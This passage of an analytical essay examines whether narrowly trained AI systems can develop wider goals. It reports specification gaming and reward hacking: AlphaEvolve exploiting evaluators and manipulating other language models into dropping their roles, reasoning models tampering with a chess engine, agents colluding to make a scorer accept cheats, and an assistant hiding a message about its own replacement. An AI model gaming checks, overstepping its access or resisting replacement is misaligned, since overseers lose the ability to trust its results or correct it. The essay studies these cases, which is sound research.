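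The knowledge that helps with a task can therefore be much broader than the task's subject. The input still limits what that knowledge can cover. Protein sequences carry a great deal of information about evolution but almost none about the computer that processes them.

### When predictions change the data

AlphaFold's outputs affect the world, including the data used to train later systems. In X-ray crystallography, researchers shine X-rays through a protein crystal and work out the protein's structure from the resulting pattern. They usually need a good first guess at the structure, and AlphaFold's predictions have supplied one for some difficult proteins. The solved structures can enter the Protein Data Bank, where developers collect new training data. AlphaFold 3's training data run to September 2021, when AlphaFold 2 was already helping researchers solve structures.

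Self-distillation is a more direct route, because predictions themselves become training examples. But training didn't reward the first network for shaping its predictions to influence its successor. Overstating its confidence could have put more of its predictions in the next training set, since DeepMind kept only the confident ones, but it would have increased the network's loss on proteins with known structures. The successor's performance also couldn't affect the first network's parameters, because DeepMind had finished adjusting them before the network made the predictions.

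The mathematics of training on a fixed dataset leads to the same conclusion. Let xᵢ be the inputs for protein i, yᵢ its recorded structure and f_θ(xᵢ) the prediction of a network with parameters θ. If ℓ measures the error on one protein, the average loss over n proteins is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training follows the slope of this loss:

dL/dθ = (1/n) Σᵢ (∂ℓ/∂f) × (df_θ(xᵢ)/dθ)

If changing θ could also change the recorded structures, the slope would contain a second term, (∂ℓ/∂yᵢ) × (dyᵢ/dθ), for the effect of moving the recorded structure yᵢ closer to the prediction. But the dataset is fixed, so dyᵢ/dθ is zero, and training can reduce the loss only by moving the prediction closer to yᵢ.

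### What would reward influence

A protein with two shapes illustrates what would have to change. Some proteins are open when alone and closed when they bind a small molecule. For one such family, AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. Suppose laboratories find a certain protein open 60% of the time when no prediction has been published. If the published prediction is "open", they choose conditions that suit the open shape and find it 70% of the time. If it is "closed", they find the closed shape 90% of the time.

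| Prediction | Error rate on data collected beforehand | Error rate on data collected after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 40% | 30% |
| Closed | 60% | 10% |

Training on the earlier data favours "open". Once that prediction is public, laboratories find the open shape more often, so a second network trained on the new data has even better reason to predict "open". The first prediction has reinforced itself. But training never favoured "closed", even though that prediction would have made the data easiest to predict. Training therefore gave the networks no incentive to exploit their effect on the data.

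Now suppose that developers publish each prediction, wait for the laboratory's result, score the prediction against it and adjust the same network by trial and error. "Closed" now scores better, and training pushes the network towards that answer because the published prediction affects the experiment. Developers could create a weaker version of this pressure by repeatedly keeping whichever network best matched the structures found after its predictions were published.

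Such a system could learn to answer "closed" for a certain kind of sequence simply because that answer had scored well, without having any concept of a laboratory. This kind of training is tempting in drug design because chemists use a model's proposals to choose which molecules to make and test, and the test results are the most useful data for improving the model.

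## Systems that had a way out of the intended task

AlphaZero could make only legal moves, so its games cannot show whether it would have won by other means if it could. Several other optimisers could get reward in ways their designers had not intended, and did. Their behaviour is good evidence that a system can stray far from its designers' intentions while pursuing a very narrow goal, but much weaker evidence that the goal itself grows wider.

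### A circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an early case, in which Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which tests many random designs, keeps those with the best scores, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process. Each design was a pattern of connections between ten transistors. A computer set up the connections on a board of programmable switches and measured the output, so the scores came from physical hardware rather than a simulation.

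The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise, to give evolution somewhere to start. Above 60 cycles per second, the score was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. For a steady signal at the target frequency, the product of the last two factors is 25,000. If the readings range from 18,000 to 22,500 and average 20,000, f_min/f_max is 0.8 and the last factor is 20,000, so the product is 16,000. A fairly unsteady signal can therefore still score well. The formula also does not require the circuit to generate the signal itself.

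In 10 of 20 runs, evolution produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target. But some circuits with high scores did not oscillate stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, with metal tracks on the circuit board serving as the aerial. These signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement for the circuits to score well. Bird and Layzell do not say how many circuits worked this way.

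Other circuits relied on the laboratory in stranger ways. Some worked only when connected to the oscilloscope that measured them, which had become part of the circuit. Others stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

None of these circuits needed a representation of a computer or a soldering iron. The evolutionary algorithm kept whatever scored well, and there were more ways to score well in the physical world than Layzell had thought of. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not practically have produced such a new sensor, because its programmers must decide in advance which outside influences can affect it. AlphaZero trained in such a simulation, where no stray signals could affect the result of a game. This supports the objection that AlphaZero's good behaviour owes a lot to its surroundings. But nothing about the radio circuits suggests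 a wider goal. The algorithm selected them for their output over two milliseconds, and the radio signals mattered only because they improved that output.

### Bugs in Q*bert

Simulated worlds can have openings too, if their programmers make mistakes. In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it with an evolutionary method that rewarded only the game score. In each round, they made 798 copies of a network, added random noise to each copy's parameters and had each copy play. They then moved the original parameters θ towards the 50 best copies:

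θ_new = θ + σ Σᵢ wᵢ εᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise in the copy ranked i, σ sets the size of the step, and wᵢ is a weight, about 8% for the best copy and about 0.02% for the fiftieth. The weight depends only on rank, so a copy that scores a million points has no more influence than one that comes first by ten points.

One of the resulting networks completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game did not move on to the second level. The researchers did not know why this bug occurred. The network triggered it in only 8 of 30 test games, which started from slightly different conditions, and scored poorly in the other 22. It averaged about 263,000 points. Networks from two other training runs with the same settings evidently did not find the bug, since they averaged only about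 16,700 and 5,100.

Another Q*bert network baited an enemy instead of completing the level. It jumped off the platform when the enemy was close behind, and the enemy followed and died. The network lost a life each time but gained enough points to earn another, so it could keep repeating the trick.

Training gave the networks no reason to distinguish points earned through a bug from any others, though a person might call the million-point score cheating. Judging by its failure rate, the network seems to have learned a sequence of jumps that sometimes triggers the bug. A network that recognised the bug and steered towards it should have reached it from most starting conditions. MuZero also played Atari games for points, so it could have exploited bugs of this kind too. Doing so would depart from the game its designers had in mind but would still happen within the game program.

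### Riding boxes in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents by self-play in a more open world. Teams of hiders and seekers moved around a simulated area with walls, ramps and boxes. Hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. The agents could also grab objects and lock them in place, but handling objects earned no reward.

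After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers later learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the area before building. The researchers expected progress to stop there, but after 380 million games, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. The simulator allowed this because agents could move even when they were off the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had not foreseen this. The hiders then learned to lock every box before the seekers could move.

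Packt Hub, a technology site, lists other exploits from the same project. Hiders exploited the simulator's collision handling to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves by running at walls with ramps at a certain angle. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away endlessly, but only when leaving the area carried no penalty. In the main experiments, Baker and colleagues set a 10-point penalty, which stopped this without changing what counted as hiding. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, writes that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics.

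The hide-and-seek agents did much less well when the task changed. Baker and colleagues trained them further on each of five new tasks in the same world and compared them with agents that started from scratch or had trained to explore. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on three tasks. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents with no previous training, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily.

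These tests measured skill rather than desire, and the researchers reset the last layer of each network before retraining it. The results are still some evidence against the idea that the hiders learned to value shelter for its own sake and carried that interest into new situations. The agents found inventive exploits, but what they had learned was closely tied to one game.

### Loopholes in mathematical checks

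AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for solutions by rewriting computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known answers to several of them, but it also exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem, which they call a "cheating phenomenon".

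One source of loopholes was a check at a limited number of points for a condition that should hold everywhere. Suppose that a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the smallest possible average, subject to some other conditions. A simple evaluator might test the function at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = 1 − 1.5 sin²(1000πx)

equals 1 at every one of these points, so it passes. Halfway between them it falls to −0.5, and its average is only 0.25. The evaluator would rate it above an honest function with an average of 0.5.

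*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes another loophole in AlphaEvolve's work, this time in geometry. AlphaEvolve was searching for a measure of a singularity (a point where a shape has a corner or crosses itself) that falls as a procedure for removing singularities advances. The inputs accidentally included a count that grew as the procedure ran. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve used this count as a clock, so its measure could fall without capturing any real improvement in the singularity.

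Georgiev and colleagues also tried two games in which AlphaEvolve's programs could question other language models. In one, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 units for a correct guess and lost 10 each time it questioned an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function but had instructions not to reveal it. At first, the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later, AlphaEvolve found ways to phrase a question so that the oracle repeated the function in its reply, and the best programs got it to do so as quickly as possible. The researchers prevented this by restricting the oracle's answers to "yes" and "no".

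The other game was a logic puzzle about three guards, some of whom lie, and three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a pair of questions that should guarantee the $110. But cheap language models played the guards and often misunderstood the questions, so the strategy earned only $83 on average across the 36 possible arrangements, compared with $70 for picking a door at random. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then turned to messages that manipulated the guards into dropping their roles and telling the truth, and these eventually earned $110 every time.

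AlphaEvolve is not a specialist system, because general language models write its programs. That makes little difference to the loophole in the geometry problem, since any search that could use the count might have discovered that it helped. It matters a great deal in the guard puzzle, where the language model's written reasoning identified the guards as language models instructed to play a role and proposed overriding those instructions. A network trained only on chess positions could not have produced that idea. Yet the goal was still a higher score from the evaluator, as in the honest solutions.

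### Language models against a chess engine

Time reported in February 2025 that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had tested seven general-purpose models against a strong chess program. Fortune (2025) identifies the program as Stockfish and says that Palisade told the models to try to win as black. The models entered their moves through a command line, a text interface that can also be used for many other tasks on a computer, so they had ways to affect the result besides chess moves.

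Some of the models had extra training to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Two of these reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, interfered with the game without any suggestion from the researchers. According to Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing*, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and R1 in about one in ten. The older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers nudged them.

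López notes in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that only OpenAI's model won by breaking the rules, in 6% of games. It tried to in 37%, so about one attempt in six worked. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the rates may be quite different for newer ones.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) adds OpenAI's later o3 to the reasoning models that interfered, and says that the other models needed a hint that normal play would not succeed. It also describes the setup as forcing a conflict between honesty and achieving the goal. That is fair, because the interference rates come from models that were told to win but had almost no chance of doing so by playing chess. The rates can't be used to estimate how often the same models would interfere with a game they were winning.

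### Why AlphaZero's clean record is not a fair comparison

AlphaZero also faced Stockfish and did nothing but play chess. This is weak evidence that general training makes systems more likely to cheat than narrow training does, because AlphaZero and the generally trained systems that cheated differ in almost every way that could matter.

| | AlphaZero | Reasoning models in Palisade's study |
|---|---|---|
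| Training | Self-play in one game | Text on a huge range of subjects, then practice at reasoning |
| Source of the goal | Value forecasts learned from game results | A written instruction to win |
| Knowledge of computers | None | Extensive |
| Available actions | Legal moves | Anything the command line allowed |
| Prospects in honest play against Stockfish | Very good | Very poor |

Any one of these differences could explain why AlphaZero did not interfere. If Palisade had accepted only legal moves, o1-preview would not have interfered either, even though its disposition would have been the same. AlphaZero also had little need for another way to win, because it could beat Stockfish at chess.

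The older language models are a better comparison, since they had the same command line and the same opponent. They interfered once they had a hint, so they had access and at least some of the necessary knowledge. They seem to have lacked the tendency to look for a way to interfere unprompted, or to treat interfering as acceptable. Still, GPT-4o and o1-preview differ in ability as well as in training, and a hint may change how a model understands its instructions.

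Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, removed more of these differences, although they did not use chess. They built eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something its developers or users would not want. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 saw that the scoring program checked only the format of the answers and made up a summary of the missing article.

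To measure the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of models. The second model in each pair was a version of the first with further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, so the two shared most of their knowledge. They also had the same instructions and available actions. In every pair, the second model exploited the scoring more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. For example, a rate of 20% would rise to between about 26% and 54%.

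The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. All of the second models had trained on mathematics and programming problems, and some had also trained on a wider range of tasks. The 43% increase suggests that a habit of exploiting scores can spread beyond the kind of task in which a model learned it. However, some of the first models struggled to make progress in the harder settings, so they may have exploited less partly because they were less able to.

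Models also exploited the scoring much less when the researchers told them not to use a particular feature of the setting, or gave them a way to give up on an impossible task. The behaviour did not disappear, so misunderstanding what the user wanted is probably only part of the explanation. Larger systems have behaved similarly. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that METR and Redwood Research found agents in an OpenAI evaluation working together for days to make the evaluation's scorer accept cheats.

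This research makes it more likely that training contributed to the behaviour of o1-preview and R1 at chess. It cannot show what AlphaZero would do with more options, because all eight models in the four pairs had already learned about computers, tests and scores from text. To find out, researchers would have to change what a specialist can do and know while keeping its training narrow.

### Wide means and narrow ends

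The exploits are easier to interpret if we separate a system's means from its ends. Its means are the parts of the world it acts on or relies on to get a result, and its ends are the results that count for their own sake. The radio circuits relied on computers across the room, but their score depended only on two milliseconds of output.

Suppose that a system chooses the action a with the highest expected reward, E[R | a], from a set of available actions A. If somebody adds an unintended action b to the set, the system will switch to it whenever

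E[R | b] > max over a in A of E[R | a]

The reward R is the same on both sides, so if a model has a 1% chance of beating Stockfish with chess moves and a 6% chance by interfering, a preference for winning is enough to make it interfere, even without a wish to control the computer. A prohibition that the model cares about would lower the value of b, but a system trained only on results has no such prohibition unless breaking it affects the results.

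Suppose that a system's objective also includes something else, W, such as staying switched on. The system maximises E[R + λW | a], where λ is the weight on W. If λ is 0.1, it will choose an action that adds 1 to W and takes 0.05 from R, because the total rises by 0.05. If λ is zero, it won't. The two systems can therefore behave differently when an action raises W but lowers R. In the Q*bert, hide-and-seek and AlphaEvolve exploits, the unintended action improved the score, so a system whose only objective was the score would also have favoured it.

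One setting from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues comes closer to the behaviour Omohundro predicted, but it has the same limitation. A model works as an email assistant and decides which messages its user should read. One message, from a colleague of the user, suggests replacing the assistant with a better one. In a second version, the colleague suggests replacing the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model is not under threat. The exploit rate is how often the model hides the first message minus how often it hides the second, or zero if the difference is negative.

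The researchers treat a positive difference as a sign that the model cares about getting a high rating, since the message implies that its work is inferior. But a model that wanted to avoid replacement would also hide the message. A high rate would be concerning under either explanation, but we could not tell from it which goal the model was pursuing. Chance variation alone can also produce a small positive rate, because negative differences count as zero.

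A system with a narrow goal can still be unsafe. The only goal of Omohundro's chess robot is to win at chess, but that goal covers all future games, so more time and more computers would almost always help. The goals in the narrow experiments covered much shorter periods. A game of hide-and-seek lasted 240 steps and a game of Q*bert at most 25,000, and nothing that happened afterwards could improve the score. A system with such a goal might still prevent itself from being switched off during a game if it knew how and the shutdown threatened its result, but it would have no reason to copy itself onto another machine to play again the next day.

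## The dispute over whether a specialist's goals could widen

Some writers argue that a system with such a narrow goal could never acquire wider goals by itself, however capable it became. Their arguments are strong for a network that nobody changes, but much weaker for one that is still being trained.

### Goals defined inside a search space

In a 2018 post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, Jan Broersen criticised Omohundro's chess robot. He doubts that programs have goals, but grants that designers find it useful to talk as if they did. His main argument is that a program can search only the options its makers let it consider, known as its search space. In chess, these are sequences of legal moves, and the makers define the goal in terms of those sequences. The program assigns a value to every position it can reach, but not to owning a second processor. Broersen concludes that the tactics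 Omohundro describes are impossible by definition. More computing power would not change this, because a faster search still goes through the same space.

This is correct for AlphaZero, but a search space limits only the options that a search compares, and those options can have effects its designers did not foresee. Layzell's evolutionary algorithm searched only the possible connections between ten transistors, yet some of its circuits worked by picking up radio signals from computers across the room. Such effects hardly matter for AlphaZero, because a chess move does little except change the board, but they could matter a great deal for a robot.

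Broersen also considers a chess program whose options extend beyond chess. He says this example begs the question, since such a program would of course find the tactics Omohundro describes. If people teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, they should not be surprised when it kills its opponent. He therefore concedes most of what Omohundro needs, because Omohundro's argument was about systems that can model their own hardware and act on the world. The remaining disagreement is about which systems people will build. The language models in Palisade's study had to win a chess game and could use a command line, so by Broersen's reasoning their interference was to be expected.

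### Desires that cannot grow

Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue for the stronger claim that a specialist could not turn itself into a general agent, one that can act in many kinds of situation, even by improving itself. They are arguing against a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which agent-like behaviour emerges spontaneously from a powerful search.

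One argument in this dispute starts from a standard philosophical account in which every action needs a belief and a desire. Better beliefs do not by themselves create a desire, just as a better map does not give a traveller a destination. On the definition used in this argument, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about, so a thermostat can have a desire without feeling anything.

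A desire is "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive, because it can combine with a belief about nearby salad to produce a desire to eat that salad. AlphaZero's desire to bring the pieces into a winning position is unproductive, because it can lead only to desires about the board. A desire to win chess matches would be more productive. Jebari and Lundborg write that if AlphaZero had that desire and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

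Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Learning can give an agent new beliefs, because the world can confirm or refute them. Looking out of the window can show someone that it is raining, but it cannot make them want rain.
2. New desires therefore come either from desires the agent already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
3. A desire that an agent derives from an older one cannot be more productive than the older one. AlphaZero can get from wanting a winning position to wanting to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not the other way round.
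4. A specialist has only unproductive desires, so it remains a specialist unless something outside it intervenes.

The third step of Jebari and Lundborg's argument conflicts with their definition of desire. If AlphaZero were disposed to do whatever it believed would lead to a winning position, and came to believe that a bribe would make its opponent blunder, it would want to pay the bribe. It would then want money, and a desire for money can direct behaviour in far more situations than a desire to move a pawn. AlphaZero doesn't want money because it has no beliefs about bribes and no way to pay them. But Jebari and Lundborg accept that a system can learn new beliefs, so the desire to win cannot by itself guarantee that the system stays narrow.

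They could answer that AlphaZero's desire concerns only legal moves on a digital board. That describes AlphaZero well, but a desire that limited is not a disposition to take whatever actions would work.

### Sheep, lawnmowers and iron ore

Jebari and Lundborg discuss the objection that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, illustrates this with a computer game in which a robot's only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. If the robot runs into a bomb, it will save no more sheep, so it has a reason to avoid bombs. It also has a reason to explore, since it might find a shorter route to the pasture, a potion that makes it faster or a gun for shooting the wolf. By the same reasoning, Tegmark expects that a superintelligence whose only goal is to play Go as well as possible would turn the solar system into a giant computer.

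Jebari and Lundborg retell the game with the wolf as the danger to the robot. They reply that a computer playing it would learn only that one sequence of left, right, up and down moves earns the highest score. They say it would not avoid other predators in the maze, as it would if it had learned to preserve itself.

Tegmark describes the robot's best strategy, while Jebari and Lundborg describe what it would learn from training, so both could be right. A network that practised in a single maze may well have memorised a route. A system that looks ahead, as MuZero does, would avoid anything that its model predicts will end the game. Whether its model recognises a new predator depends largely on how varied its training was, and an analysis of belief and desire cannot settle that.

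Another objection concerns machines that act in the physical world. An automatic lawnmower might learn that sticks jam it and then want to remove the tree that drops them. Jebari and Lundborg think people read too much into such machines. They say a Roomba vacuum cleaner moves at random and changes direction when it bumps into something, without trying to clean the room. This is convincing for the Roomba, but only because of how it chooses its movements. If a lawnmower searched for the plan that would leave the least uncut grass by the end of summer, knew where the sticks came from, and could fell the tree, the best plan might well include felling it.

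Jebari and Lundborg also invent a difficult case, called Iron Ore AI. It has a productive desire, to make pig iron from iron ore, but few beliefs and little intelligence, so its creators take it for a specialist. As it improves, it learns that there is a lot of ore under human settlements and that people would resist if it removed the settlements, so it begins to plan against them. Jebari and Lundborg agree that building such a machine would be reckless, but they think, without arguing for it at length, that only someone who wanted a general agent would be likely to build one.

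The case of Iron Ore AI is consistent with Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion, because the machine's desire was productive from the start. But it makes the conclusion much less reassuring, because the machine behaves like a specialist as long as it knows little. Its creators could rely on the argument only if they already knew which kind of desire it had, and Jebari and Lundborg offer no test for this.

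### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, published a reply soon after the paper appeared. His most serious objection is to the claim that an agent's desires can be reinforced only from within. If that were true, it would be hard to explain how an AI gets its first desire in any domain. Ngo thinks that Jebari and Lundborg confuse two processes. A system can work out that something new would help it satisfy an old desire, or something can modify the system itself. Training is the second process, because an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters) turns a network with random parameters, which has no desires, into one that wants to win at the computer game StarCraft.

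Some researchers call the network the agent and treat the optimiser as separate, so they say an outside influence gave the network a new desire. Others describe a single agent that contains both and developed the desire itself. The parameters change in exactly the same way under either description. Ngo concludes that the distinction between a system that becomes general spontaneously and one that its developers make general by accident depends on an arbitrary choice about what counts as part of the agent.

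Jebari and Lundborg might say that a random network and its optimiser already form a general agent, since the optimiser can adapt the network to so many situations. Ngo answers that Bostrom's example, an evolutionary search, would then count as a general agent too, because it is also an optimiser. In that case, Bostrom would not have been describing a general agent that emerges from a non-general one, and Jebari and Lundborg's paper would have no claim to argue against. Ngo also thinks it is a stretch to call such a blind process a general agent.

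This is a strong reply, and Jebari and Lundborg's treatment of evolution supports it. They accept that natural selection gave animals productive desires, and they count it as an outside influence, "a kind of programmer". This does not worry them, because evolution took billions of years and evolutionary computation is slow unless researchers guide it. But training a neural network is more like natural selection than like a programmer writing down a desire, and AlphaZero became superhuman after less than a day of training.

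Training can also install a desire that nobody intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that received a reward only when it collected a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. Going to the end is no wider a goal than collecting the coin, but the example raises a problem for the argument about self-improvement. A chess program that could run its own training might do so purely to play better chess, and acquire a disposition that did not come from its desire for a winning position. Omohundro expected advanced systems to guard against such accidents, but a program with no representation of its own goal could not.

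### What "superintelligent" means

Ngo also objects to the claim that AlphaZero is superintelligent with regard to its own goal. The published paper cites a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who write in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". According to Ngo, Jebari and Lundborg misquote this as the ability to achieve *its* goals. Legg and Hutter's formal measure makes the difference clear:

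Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ(π)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ, each with its own rewards. V_μ(π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments count for more. In a toy version with four equally weighted environments, a chess program that scores 1 at chess and 0 elsewhere has an intelligence of 0.25, while an agent that scores 0.5 in all four has an intelligence of 0.5.

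Ngo argues that a rock with the goal of doing nothing would be superintelligent in Jebari and Lundborg's usage, because it would be better at doing nothing than any human, since people eventually have to eat. He has a similar complaint about unproductive desires. If a vacuum cleaner merely follows instructions, he says, saying that it desires to follow them adds nothing, though he regards this as mostly a dispute about words.

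The argument about desires would work just as well with "superhuman at chess" in place of "superintelligent". But under the correct definition, AlphaZero is not an example of a superintelligence that stayed narrow, because it does not greatly outperform people across many domains, as the systems in Bostrom's scenarios do.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler gives a different reason to expect narrow goals. He accepts that AI could become far more capable than people, but doubts that it would need wide aims. He describes AI as a collection of services that perform limited tasks, such as translating a sentence or beating a Go master. Some of these services would develop new ones.

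Several of Drexler's examples come from games. When DeepMind trained agents on multiple Atari games, its researchers could not simply add up the points. They had to keep adjusting the scores so that each game provided a useful learning signal. Drexler takes this as evidence that rewards guide training and are not something the trained agent values. He also points out that a world-beating Go system need not "know" that it is playing a game.

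In his view, optimisation usually makes a system narrower. A race car, for example, is optimised for speed and cannot carry a load of passengers. If developers penalise the use of computing resources, training will tend to remove abilities that do not help with the task, including the ability to plan for other things.

Drexler recalls a conversation from around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, noted that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead a machine to turn all accessible resources into chess-playing hardware. Drexler accepts this reasoning for goals without limits on their scope or duration, but not for limited tasks. If a program has one minute to choose a move and taking over another computer would take an hour, the takeover could not improve the move, and planning it would waste time. A more intelligent program would have no more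 reason to attempt it. Drexler supports this with Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. If so, a highly intelligent system can have a goal that expires in a minute.

Drexler's argument, unlike Broersen's, does not depend on the system being ignorant of the outside world. A good translation system might know a lot about history, chemistry and human motives and still have no aim beyond translating the current sentence. Drexler's argument might therefore extend to language models, whereas the argument from AlphaZero's lack of information cannot.

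But the orthogonality thesis shows only that such systems are possible, and developers may not build or train them that way. Drexler acknowledges that people could combine services into an agent with wide aims, and that evolutionary pressures could produce troublesome, unintended agent-like behaviour. He also imagines a reinforcement learning system with internet access whose objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could do this by betting that share prices will fall and then crashing a power grid.

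One of Drexler's forecasts has held up poorly. He saw no compelling reason to train a single system on a comprehensive range of very different tasks. *Book Review* (2019), an essay on his report, likewise said there was no reason to write one AI that both translates languages and plays Go, when Google Translate and AlphaGo did these jobs separately. General-purpose language models now use a single network to translate, write programs and play chess. Drexler's report already contained a hint of this in its description of a Google model that translated 12 language pairs nearly as well as models dedicated to one pair, without using more parameters. Superhuman Go still does not require a general agent, but developers have found other reasons to build general systems.

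### One chess network under three kinds of training

If DeepMind left a trained AlphaZero chess network running for ten years without further training, its parameters would stay fixed and it would evaluate a given position the same way throughout. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) notes that AlphaZero does not modify its own objectives or explore outside its domain. Ngo has no reason to disagree with Broersen about this case, because no optimiser is changing the network. Even if DeepMind restarted self-play, every new training example would still be a chess position with a chess result.

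Suppose that DeepMind trains the same network on shogi. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a category of agent that masters a single game but cannot transfer its skill even to closely related ones. The chess network belongs in this category, so engineers would first have to adapt its inputs and outputs to shogi. Jebari and Lundborg say that an AI trained on chess would need new loss functions to play Tetris. But AlphaZero's loss function is the same for chess and shogi, except that *z* is the result of a shogi game. Changing the game is enough, so the engineers do not have to write down a new desire.

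The network might end up with separate habits for the two games, or it might learn to steer towards a win in whichever game it is playing. The second outcome would give it a wider goal than before, though one still confined to board games. Jebari and Lundborg count training as an outside influence, so their argument is consistent with both outcomes.

Finally, suppose that engineers connect the network to a robot and train it in a richer world. The robot can play one game a day for 100 days, always wins, and receives a reward of 1 for each win. After each day there is a 2% chance that its power supply fails permanently. If it does nothing about this, its expected number of wins is

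1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁹⁹ ≈ 43

If the robot instead spends every tenth day on maintenance, and this prevents all failures, it wins 90 games. Training will therefore favour maintenance, even though the reward counts only chess games, provided that the robot can do the maintenance and tries it often enough to learn its value.

The trained robot might follow a fixed routine every tenth day, or it might plan to protect its power supply in order to play more chess. It might even want a secure power supply for its own sake and keep protecting it when there was no more chess to play. All three would earn the same reward in training. Jebari and Lundborg could correctly say that an outside influence produced the result, but this would not help the robot's owners predict what it would do next.

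Broersen, Jebari and Lundborg are therefore right that a fixed specialist like AlphaZero cannot acquire wider goals. But we cannot work out from their arguments which goals the robot would learn, because that depends on how training generalises.

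## Whether these systems could have shown wider goals at all

If we cannot work out by argument which goals training produces, we can look at how trained systems behave. AlphaZero, MuZero and AlphaFold have shown no wider goals in an enormous number of games and predictions. But this record is evidence of narrow goals only if systems with wider goals would have behaved differently.

### What a wider goal would need in order to show

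Suppose a chess program has the goal of running on more processors as well as the goal of winning. To pursue the first goal deliberately, it needs an action that affects how many processors it gets, an input that indicates when the action is worth taking, and an internal representation that links the action to processors. Each of these is a channel, a route between the system and the world outside its task.

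Silver and colleagues encode each of AlphaZero's chess moves as one of 64 squares to pick a piece up from and one of 73 ways to move it, which gives 4,672 combinations. Most of these are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest. The remaining options are all chess moves, so AlphaZero cannot choose to do anything else, such as buy a processor.

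AlphaZero's input for chess consists of 119 grids. Of these, 112 describe the last eight positions, with fourteen grids for each. The other seven give the player's colour, the number of moves played, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress. None of the grids describes the computer or the people around it.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post that states much of the objection well, wrongly claims that a chess program doesn't know that the boards it receives come from the same game. AlphaZero receives the recent history of the game, a count of repeated positions and a count of moves. The Go version also receives eight positions, as *Learning to Play* confirms. A network with this input could have a goal about the course of a game, such as making it last. But the input carries nothing over from one game to the next, so it provides no basis for a goal about later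 games.

A network's activations hold no more information about outside events than its input does, so AlphaZero's representations cannot supply what its input lacks. A system can use an outside influence without representing it, as the radio circuits did, but only if selection or training rewards the result. AlphaZero's training included no outside influence whose use could be rewarded.

### Goals that agree on every legal move

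The post mainly argues that many utility functions look like "trying to win" when the only options are valid chess moves, but few of them still do in the wider world. A program's moves therefore cannot show which of these functions it has. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well.

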